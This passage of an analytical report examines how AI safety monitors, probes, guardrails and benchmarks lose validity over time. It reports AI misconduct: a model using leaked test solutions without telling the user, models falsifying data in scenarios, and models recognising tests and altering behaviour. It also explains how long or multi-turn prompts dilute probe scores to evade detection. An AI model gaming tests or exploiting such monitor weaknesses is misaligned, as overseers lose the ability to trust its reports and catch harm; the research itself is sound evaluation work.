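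Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the activations of seven open models. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the training collections, but between 0% and 43% accurate on harmful prompts from two other collections, because they labelled most unfamiliar prompts as benign.

To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers told GPT-4o to replace each harmful term with a harmless one that looked or sounded similar, without changing the grammar or the number of words. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for all of these "cleaned" prompts is benign, although they kept the telltale wording. With Gemma-3-4B, three types of classifier were 99% accurate on familiar data but only about 23% to 30% accurate on the cleaned prompts, so they raised false alarms on at least 70% of them.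 Across all the models and collections in this test, accuracy on cleaned prompts ranged from 8% to 37%.

The cleaned prompts do not resemble real use, so an operator should not expect a 70% false alarm rate. For example, the instructions to GPT-4o suggest changing "launder money" to "lauder clothes", which nobody would type. The harmless questions in XSTest are closer to real use, and the classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of them.

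When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the classifiers depend on wording. But classifiers that label most unfamiliar text as benign would also do well on almost any harmless text in a new style. Rewording the harmful prompts as well would be a stricter test, since a classifier that had learned to detect harm would still flag them. These classifiers missed harmful prompts in other collections, which suggests they would miss the reworded ones too.

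The models themselves could recognise harm. When the researchers asked three of them whether a prompt was malicious, the models were right at least 96% of the time. A basic classifier that only counts words and short phrases also exceeded 95% accuracy on most of the familiar collections, so a probe's high accuracy on those collections is no evidence that it detects harm.

### Learning obedience instead of truth

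Probes for lying have a similar weakness. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers to factual questions from three models. Each model answered once as an ordinary assistant and once in a role, such as a "staunch flat-earther", that made it give the wrong answer.

A probe could tell these answers apart by detecting the role instructions rather than the falsehood, so the researchers also placed both answers after the same role instructions. Another test separated truth from obedience to instructions. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the probe compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The table shows the AUC of several probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

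| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same role instructions | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts stated under orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and false replies in the same chat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Similar statements, plus questions with orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

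An AUC near zero means the probe almost always rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient correct one. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on this test. Models normally obey instructions and tell the truth at the same time, so ordinary training examples do little to train a probe to distinguish the two.

The researchers built the probe in the last row and trained it on examples that set truth against instructions, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its result with the same role instructions is more impressive, although that test also rewards ignoring an instruction. Passing the known tests does not guarantee success either. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same role instructions, so some other cue must have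 misled it.

Testing a probe on new topics is less informative. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography, and the probe then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies on all three topics shared a template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template.

A probe can fail on a new kind of lie even when the model contains a usable signal for it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes for five kinds of truth, from logical to ethical, worked well on one another's examples but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A single probe trained on all these kinds together did well on each, so the model did contain a usable signal, which the probes trained on narrower examples had missed. This result does not show whether the combined probe would detect a kind of lie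 absent from its training.

### Choosing which directions a probe may use

If a probe relies on the wrong features, restricting it to better ones may help. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B:

1. They ran the model on role-playing scenarios in which it responded honestly or deceptively, and averaged its activations over each response.
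2. They found the direction along which these averages varied most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. They kept the first 100 of these directions, which statisticians call principal components.
3. For each direction, they collected the eight responses with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. A language model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how well it would carry over to other situations.
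4. They repeated the rating and kept the 19 directions that received the highest score awarded, a 6, both times.
5. They trained a new probe on the same role-playing examples, using only each response's position along those 19 directions.

If v₁ to v₁₉ are the chosen directions and x is a response's standardised activations, the new probe's score is

score = w₁(v₁ · x) + w₂(v₂ · x) + … + w₁₉(v₁₉ · x) + b.

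Training fits only the 19 coefficients and the constant b, so the probe cannot use a surface cue that lies along a rejected direction.

| Held-out dataset | AUC, all directions | AUC, 19 directions | AUC, benchmark | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

The benchmark comes from a search that added one direction at a time, choosing whichever most improved AUC on labelled examples from the held-out dataset. An operator facing a new kind of deception would not have those labels. A probe trained directly on sandbagging examples did slightly better than the benchmark, reaching 0.869, and measured against that probe the method closed 21% of the gap. On a third dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

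By the bell-curve formula used earlier for frozen probes, a probe with an AUC of 0.881 would catch about a quarter of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate, and one with an AUC of 0.662 would catch about 4%. The method improves the ranking, but neither probe would be adequate as the only monitor.

The experiment is more useful for explaining why the ordinary probe failed. The 100 directions contained enough information to detect deception in every dataset, but the directions that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred to other datasets no better than the full set did. This supports the view that the probe had learned features of the role-playing scenarios. The evidence comes from one small model and one training dataset.

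### Longer prompts and conversations

A monitor can recognise an attack and still give the whole prompt a low score. Suppose that a probe scores every token (a word or part of a word) and averages the results. If h of the n tokens belong to the attack and score a on average, and the others score b, then

prompt score = (h × a + (n − h) × b) / n.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a prompt's mean token score is above 0. If an attack has 200 tokens that score 5 each and all other tokens score −1, a 300-token prompt containing the attack has a mean score of 3, which is above the threshold. In a 900,000-token prompt, the mean falls to about −0.999, although the attack's tokens still score 5 each.

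In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found this problem while developing probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They made long test prompts by placing a harmful request before, after or between whole code repositories.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
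|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention probe) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest weighted average of any ten tokens in a row | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens, one version | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 82.1% |

Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, but the probe that looked for the highest ten-token average did nearly as well without any long training examples. Short examples were therefore enough to teach a probe what an attack looks like, and the main problem was how it combined the token scores. Using only the highest-scoring tokens can instead cause false alarms, because a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that might score high, just as a larger face database has more faces that might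 match falsely.

In conversations, the ten-token probe missed 26% of attacks in which the user began with harmless or ambiguous requests and became explicitly malicious over several turns, although its training had included such conversations. Length does not explain these misses. An intention spread over several messages may not be recognizable from any short run of tokens. The study covered only what users sent, not Gemini's replies.

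*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) separates the effect of length from that of surrounding text in tests of 15 configurations of guardrails, which are language models that label text as safe or unsafe. When the researchers surrounded harmful text with neutral Wikipedia passages, average detection fell from 76% at about 250 words to 25% at about 32,000. When they instead repeated the harmful text to reach the same lengths, detection fell from 85% to 68%. Surrounding text therefore reduced detection more than length did, though repetition may understate the effect of length because it gives the guardrail many chances to detect the harm.

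In a further test on six guardrails, hiding everything except the harmful text raised detection from 48% to 70%. Showing an equal amount of random surrounding text instead lowered it to 24%. The guardrails and the harmful text stayed the same, so this is direct evidence that the surrounding text caused many of the misses.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model may represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. A fixed truth probe could therefore classify a statement as true early in the conversation and the same statement as false later, even though the model's weights have not changed.

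### Transcripts of agents at work

Transcripts from AI agents contain tool calls, error messages and intermediate steps as well as conversation. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, tested a small guardrail, Qwen3Guard-0.6B, that had learned from prompts and replies. They measured its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe cases detected):

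F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The guardrail scored 85 out of 100 on a standard set of prompts but 9.8 on agent transcripts. A version with almost seven times as many weights did no better on the transcripts, scoring 8.3.

These scores come from different cases, and the transcripts may have contained unfamiliar kinds of harm as well as being in an unfamiliar format. Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 existing cases as prompts, replies, conversations and agent transcripts, then retrained the guardrail to treat all versions of a case alike. Its score on the separate set of agent transcripts rose to 66.4, while its scores on prompts and replies changed by about one point at most.

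The retraining does not completely isolate the effect of format, because the rewritten transcripts also introduced failures specific to agents. But a plot of the original guardrail's internal states also suggests that format mattered. Safe and unsafe cases were fairly well separated when presented as prompts and replies, but mixed together when presented as transcripts. The guardrail had apparently learned to recognise harm only in the formats it knew, so its failure falls between the first two explanations.

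### Changing language among users

Users also give existing words new meanings. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 words, including "snowflake" and "ratchet", that acquired a hateful sense and kept their ordinary one. A monitor that learned only the ordinary sense will miss the insult, and a filter that blocks "snowflake" will also block posts about the weather.

Repeated tests on later text often show falling scores. Franzese and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which hate-speech classifiers lost more than 10% to 15% of their average F1 on text written long after their training period. Scores can also drop suddenly. According to *No Time Like the Present* (2022), outdated classifiers of vaccine opinions lost about 20% of their performance in early 2020, when the pandemic began to attract worldwide attention.

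A falling score can also have other causes. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and most other models also got worse at detecting hate. The researchers suggest that models rely on older word associations and miss newer ones.

But the share of hateful posts also seems to have changed, which affects a monitor's F1 even if its error rates stay the same. FLAN-T5-small, a very weak model, never correctly identified a hateful post and apparently labelled everything harmless. If a share p of the posts is harmless, the F1 of such a model for harmless posts is 2p / (1 + p). Its published scores of 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022 therefore imply that 50% of the posts were harmless in 2017 and 71% in 2022. Combining those shares with GPT-4o's scores for hateful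 and harmless posts gives a rough estimate of GPT-4o's error rates.

| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that were hateful | 50% | 29% |
| GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Share of hateful posts that GPT-4o detected | 81% | 81% |
| Share of harmless posts that GPT-4o flagged | 31% | 36% |

If GPT-4o had kept its error rates from the 2017 posts on the 2022 mix of posts, its F1 would have been 0.63. The change in mix therefore explains about four-fifths of the fall, and there is no sign that GPT-4o missed more hate in the later posts. The estimate assumes that both models' scores cover the same posts, and the 2017 sample seems to contain only about 100. The models with known training dates were also trained on text up to 2021 or later, so the experiment did not test an old monitor on new language.

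Another experiment in *Hatevolution* isolates vocabulary better. It uses 341 pairs of sentences that differ only in that one has a newly coined term where the other has an older term with the same meaning. Six of the 20 models gave the two sentences different labels in more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Since the sentences in each pair mean the same thing, most of these differences must be due to a mistake on one of them. Replacing the older terms with ordinary synonyms instead would show how many of the mistakes are due to the new words and how many to any change of wording.

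### When the definition changes

A monitor can also become wrong when people change what they want it to detect. For example, a platform may decide to allow a slur that the group it once insulted has reclaimed. The monitor still gives the same posts the same scores, but the correct labels have changed.

This problem arises for guardrails when each customer writes its own rules. On a test where the supplied policy determines what counts as a violation, the original Qwen3Guard-0.6B had an F1 of 4.3. Another guardrail, trained to apply policies, scored 87.6 on that test but 7.1 on the agent transcripts. Qwen3Guard's low score does not show that it was bad at detecting harm as its developers defined it.

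For lie detectors, the definition of a lie is in dispute. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as its ordinary assistant self. If a lie had to contradict the beliefs of the role the model is playing, the flat-earther's answer would be honest, and a probe that classified it as honest would be right. The test with the brackets avoids this dispute because 7 and 6 make 13 under either definition.

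The word "deception" may also cover several properties. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares the scores of probes for different kinds of deception in one model. Some pairs of scores rise together, others move in opposite directions, and others are unrelated. A company that starts looking for a different kind of deception may therefore need a different probe, even if its policy still says "deception".

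To isolate the effect of a changed definition, researchers have to keep the texts fixed. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) does this by applying different definitions of hate speech to the same test examples. A platform could do the same over time by asking moderators to relabel a sample of old posts under its current rules. If the monitor agrees with the old labels but not the new ones, it still works as designed, and the platform needs new labels before retraining.

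## What happens when the same test set is used on successive models

Developers run many of the same tests on each new model, and those tests can go out of date just as a monitor's training examples can. A test has three stored parts: the questions, the expected answers or scoring rules, and a grader, which may be a short program or another language model. The score may change because the new model is better or worse, but also because the model phrases its answers differently, has seen the questions before, or recognises the test, or because the grader has changed.

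### A change of habit that looked like a loss of ability

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In the first version of the paper, they asked both whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

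All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behavior had changed but its ability had not, because neither version was really checking for divisors.

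Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own and reported that overall accuracy had fallen from 84.0% to 51.1%. The accuracy on composites can be calculated from these figures and the earlier ones for primes.

| GPT-4 version | Correct on primes | Correct on composites | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

A test made only of composites would have shown a large improvement.

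The March score of 84% is also weak evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes. About 67% of the composite numbers in the range used, 1,000 to 20,000, end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who looked only at the last digit, calling those numbers composite and the rest prime, would also score about 84%. This probably explains why the March version did so much worse on Narayanan and Kapoor's composites, which had no factors below 30.

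GPT-4 had still changed for the worse by June. In March, telling it to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June the instruction made no difference, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Accuracy also fell from 83.6% to 35.2% on a task that required counting "happy numbers", which are defined by repeatedly summing the squares of a number's digits. Those answers were counts, so a one-sided set of yes-or-no questions cannot explain the fall. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in a model's behavior can hurt users as much as a loss of ability, since software built around the old prompts may stop working.

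The paper's coding test had a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it ran exactly as written, and the June version had started adding text around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. A tester can often tell a change in behavior from a loss of ability by removing the extra text or rewording the prompt and checking whether the score recovers.

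### When the grader changes

The clearest evidence that graders go out of date comes from Perspective, an online toxicity-scoring service that researchers used for years to measure how often language models produced offensive text. Its owners retrained it from time to time, often without telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore a well-known set of about 100,000 prompts that it had first scored by September 2020. The text was identical, so any difference in the scores came from the grader. The number of prompts rated as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives it as 49%.

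Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was only about six months old. On its main toxicity measure, 13 models' scores changed, which caused 24 changes in rank, including for some models whose own scores had stayed the same. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Newer versions of Perspective usually gave lower scores, so a researcher who compared a new model's fresh score with an old model's published one would have seen progress even if there had been none.

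Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to put old and new models on the same scale by rescoring all their outputs with Perspective.

Many developers now use a language model as the judge, and they replace it when a newer one comes out. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three such replacements on a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals. They describe a judge's score as

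score = g(w · z + b),

where z is a list of the judge's assessments of a proposal's qualities, such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight it gives to each, b is its general leniency, and g turns the total into a mark. If only b changes, every proposal moves the same way and a simple correction restores the old scale. A change in w reverses the order of some proposals, and no correction to the old scores can recover the new order. If g becomes nearly flat, different proposals get the same mark.

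| Judge replaced | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Share of top 30% replaced | Separation of sound from flawed proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 1.88 to 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be zero) | 39% | 1.00 to 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 0.73 to 0.24 |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same mark. Choosing 30% of the proposals at random would have replaced 70% of the old judge's top 30%, and the new judge's selection matched the old one not much better than that. Yet it wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Someone who read the justifications without checking the spread of marks would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

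The Qwen and Gemma replacements are less alarming but present a harder choice. Both new judges were better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones, so a developer who kept the old judge to keep results comparable would be using a worse one. Some of the turnover in the top 30% is also noise, because the judges' marks vary slightly from run to run.

A newer judge is not always better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive releases of MiniMax models on four sets of human-labelled judgments and found no statistically significant improvement from any release to the next. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) looks for items that an earlier version of a judge labelled correctly and a later version got wrong. It warns developers not to assume that a prompt validated on one version will work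 on the next.

A developer who has kept the old model's answers can tell a change in the model from a change in the judge. Suppose an old model scored 70 with the old judge and a new model scores 78 with the new one. If the new judge gives the old model's stored answers 76, then six of the eight points come from the judge and two from the model. This works for a change in leniency, but with a judge like the new Mistral, both averages would mean little. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a method for continuously attributing score changes to the model or the judge, and tests it by secretly giving the judge a stricter scoring prompt.

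### Known questions and full marks

The questions themselves can also go stale. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can answer from memory. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and would otherwise answer a share a correctly, then

observed score = c + (1 − c) × a.

A model that can solve 60% of a test's problems without having seen them would score 68% if it had memorised the answers to a fifth of them. An eight-point rise between versions could therefore come entirely from leaked test questions. The usual check is to write new questions of the same difficulty and compare the scores, though it is hard to be sure the difficulty matches.

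Answers can also leak through the test environment. Anthropic gave its Claude models coding tasks and deliberately left the solutions in the files. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), 70.1% of the time Claude Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user. If an ordinary coding benchmark accidentally leaked solutions this way, a correct solution would be poor evidence of programming skill.

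A test is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 98% on the second version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorisation is unlikely to be the main reason, because the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems, whose answers it could not have memorised.

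A saturated test is still good evidence that a model can do what the test requires, but it is poor at ranking models. Suppose one model fails 2% of the time on a kind of problem and another fails 0.2%. On a test of 50 such problems, the weaker model gets full marks about 36% of the time and the stronger one about 90%. Both get full marks about a third of the time, even though one fails ten times as often.

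For safety tests, it helps to compare failure rates instead of success rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to one kind of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page are meant to redirect the model, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This is a gain of only 3.56 percentage points, but the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI has retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models saturated them.

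Saturation can also leave a safety question unanswered. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and the model's score fell in the range associated with one of the company's risk thresholds. But Anthropic judged the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the campaigns targeted simulated people.

Even a new test may not challenge models for long. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted weaknesses, to test whether models could find a way in by themselves. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes the experiment, which was run with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Both models solved the test. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra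 took five hours and that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

Developers often replace a saturated test with a harder one made from cases that current models get wrong. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks, which test responses to sensitive requests, this way. This keeps scores away from the ceiling but biases the comparison against the older models. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on a random tenth of prompts, independently of each other. A test made from the first model's failures would give the first model 0% if it repeated its mistakes and the second about 90%. Similarly, OpenAI says it expects earlier models to score lower on its jailbreak tests, because the prompts were designed to get around those models' safety training. To check that the new model had not just learned to resist a familiar attacker, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it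 had not used in training.

### When the model recognises the test

A model can also recognise a test without having seen the questions before. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Needham and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "evaluation awareness" for this and showed that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test overstates how safe the model is in use.

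The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) defines the two measures AISI uses for a model's awareness of being tested. Prompted awareness is how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked. Unprompted awareness is how often it mentions being tested without being asked, in its answers or its written reasoning. Companies usually report unprompted awareness.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra come from two tests. In one, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, and had the new model redo the last step of each with simulated tools. In the other, Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, placed the model in six scenarios designed to provoke deception or sabotage.

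| Setting | Model | Share of runs with spoken awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Original staff use of Codex | Several | 0.76% |
| Replayed Codex tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed Codex tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

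Models sometimes suspect a test during real work, so the 0.76% rate is a useful baseline. Replaying real tasks produces a rate much closer to that baseline than invented scenarios do, but GPT-6 Astra still mentioned testing about 13 times as often as the models in the original traffic.

In the replayed tasks, OpenAI's monitor found serious misbehaviour in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 34 of GPT-6 Astra's, a fall of 53%. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned testing, the fall was about 57%, so stated awareness of testing does not explain the improvement. In one of Apollo's scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Even if half of GPT-6 Astra's runs were excluded as test-aware and all 17 failures were among the rest, the rate would be only 0.34%. But Apollo concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour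 were not substantial evidence either way, because the model often mentioned being tested and there had been little time for testing.

Apollo's caution is reasonable because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats spoken awareness as only a lower bound on actual awareness. Anthropic found direct signs of unspoken awareness in Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activations into words. The model voiced awareness of being tested about as often as earlier models did, but in some transcripts its activations indicated that it took the situation for a test even though it never wrote so.

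In some of these cases the model behaved well. In others it apparently thought the environment was fake, understood that the test was whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Recognizing a test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Anthropic mostly examined transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, from an early version of the model, so the findings do not show how common either pattern is.

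Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, voiced awareness of being tested much more than earlier models did, but that the effects on its behaviour were only modest. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open models. But when Anthropic altered the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress this awareness, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave. The two findings may be compatible, because if unspoken recognition is what affects behaviour, deleting the sentence that mentions it would change little.

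Reusing the same scenarios probably makes it easier for models to recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic decided not to publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on a set of tests about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that the model often mentioned being tested and that the set consisted of many variants of only three core scenarios. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded much like contaminated tests. The comparison is apt, but replacing the questions helps less here than it does with contamination, because a model can recognise an artificial situation it has never seen before.

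### One name, several models

A test result applies to a particular set of weights with particular safeguards, and these can change while the product name users see stays the same. OpenAI updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in October 2026 without changing their names, and published new safety results in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's list of safety documents, shows another update to Luna on 29 October. Anyone citing a safety result for GPT-6 Luna therefore has to give a date as well as a name.

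Safeguards can change a result even when the underlying model stays the same. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. With the separate screening software switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the configurations with full safeguards refused throughout. The claim "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses these requests" could have been true or false in the same few weeks, depending on the variant.

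A single name can even cover two models in one conversation. When a safety filter flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that one of those apps recorded the switch in a separate log, so evaluators had to search that log to find out which model had answered. Through the API, which lets other programs send requests to the model, the same prompt produced a refusal. The evaluator could then count the task as a failure or send it to Opus 4.8, so two evaluators could get different scores for Fable 5 without either making a mistake.

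This complicates alignment tests too, because the older model receives exactly the prompts that the filter flags as risky. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its filters and fallback models in place, it found slightly worse behaviour on several measures than without them. Anthropic adds that the fallback models are also less capable of giving dangerous help.

An outside company that sells access to a model might also substitute a cheaper one under the same name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses several ways of hiding this, including mixing in the cheaper model at random and using the advertised one only for prompts that look like a benchmark. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that counters the second method by sending ordinary-looking questions only once each.

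Random mixing is harder to catch. Suppose that an auditor computes some statistic for each answer, and that answers from the substitute differ by one standard deviation on average. If the company uses the substitute for a share ρ of requests, the average shifts by only ρ standard deviations. To detect this with a margin of three standard errors, the auditor needs about

N = (3 / ρ)² answers.

The required number of answers is 9 if the company always uses the substitute, 900 if it does so for a tenth of requests, and 90,000 for a hundredth. More sensitive statistics would reduce these numbers, but the numbers would still grow rapidly as ρ falls.

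An honest provider can also look dishonest. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that providers choose their own sampling settings and default instructions, usually without documenting them, and that these choices change the answers even when the provider is running the advertised weights. The paper's method allows for such differences, but the auditor must have a copy of the advertised model's weights. Outside auditors therefore can't use it on closed models such as GPT-6 and Claude, whose customers mostly have to trust the developer's account of what is running.

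Suppose a model passed an alignment test and its developer has since updated it under the same name. If the old version had no failures in 10,000 runs, its failure rate on such tests is below about 3/10,000, or 0.03%, with 95% confidence. If the developer runs only 300 of the tests on the new version and it passes them all, those runs show only that its failure rate is below about 1%. To rely on the earlier 10,000 runs as well, the developer would have to assume that the update had not affected the behaviour, which is what the new runs were meant to check. The old result is still some evidence that the developer's training methods tend to produce well-behaved models, but it cannot rule out a new fault.

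### The case for keeping old tests

If developers respond to these problems by writing new tests for every model, so that the questions, the grader and the model all change together, nobody can tell whether the new model is better. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare scores in older system cards directly with new ones. To allow comparison, it runs some earlier models on the current tests, but it may use later versions of those models, so the figures can differ from those published at launch.

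Fixed tests are particularly useful for detecting deterioration. SecureBio noticed the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra because earlier pre-release models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had behaved differently with the same screening software switched off. A test with no earlier results might have revealed the low refusal rate, but not that it was a change. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings four days after getting access, and received updated configurations a week later. OpenAI also checks each new model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. Failing such a test is a clear warning, but passing it is weak evidence of safety, since the developer has had time to train against those attacks.

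As a test ages, passing it becomes less informative because the questions spread and models learn to recognise the scenarios. A new failure is usually still worth investigating, but the prime-number dispute shows that the tester should first check whether only the model's habits or answer format have changed.

Developers can introduce new questions and still compare models to some extent by running at least one model on both the old and new tests. If model B beat model A on the old test and model C beats model B on the new one, C is probably better than A, provided that both tests measure the same ability. This inference is weaker if B scored close to full marks on the old test, or if the developer built the new test from B's mistakes. The method also requires that B still be available. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept old versions of its models for only a few months.

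## Remedies that have been tried, and what they cost

An operator with an out-of-date reference can collect a new one, let the system update the old one as people use it, or buy software that works better with the old one. For government records, monitors and test sets, the usual remedy is another check before anyone relies on the result. The evidence is strongest for better software and weakest for correcting records.

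### Renewal on a schedule

A US passport lasts ten years for anyone aged 16 or older and five years for a child, according to the U.S. Department of State. Deb and colleagues estimate that an adult's face-match score falls by 1.0 to 1.4 standard deviations in ten years. At the rate estimated from Singh and colleagues' school photographs, a child's score falls by about 1.35 standard deviations in five years. Adult and child passports should therefore be about equally hard to match when they expire, though the studies used different software. The ten-year period is less suitable for someone who has just turned 16, because their face is still changing and the photograph has to last until they are 26.

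Some officials want photographs renewed more often. Biometric Update's *MSU researchers investigate how aging can affect facial recognition systems* quotes Pete Langenfeld of the Michigan State Police, who advised taking new images every four to five years. His advice was for offices that issue civil documents, since the police mostly get a new photograph only when they arrest someone again. That interval is a year or two shorter than the roughly six years for which Best-Rowden and Jain's matcher still recognised 99% of people. On the same Florida archive, a newer version of the matcher extended that period to 10.5 years, so an office with current software probably doesn't need to renew photographs so often.

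An agency can calculate an interval from the model of gradual drift. If it wants to keep false non-matches below 0.1%, the longest interval is

t = (m − T − 3.09 × s) / b,

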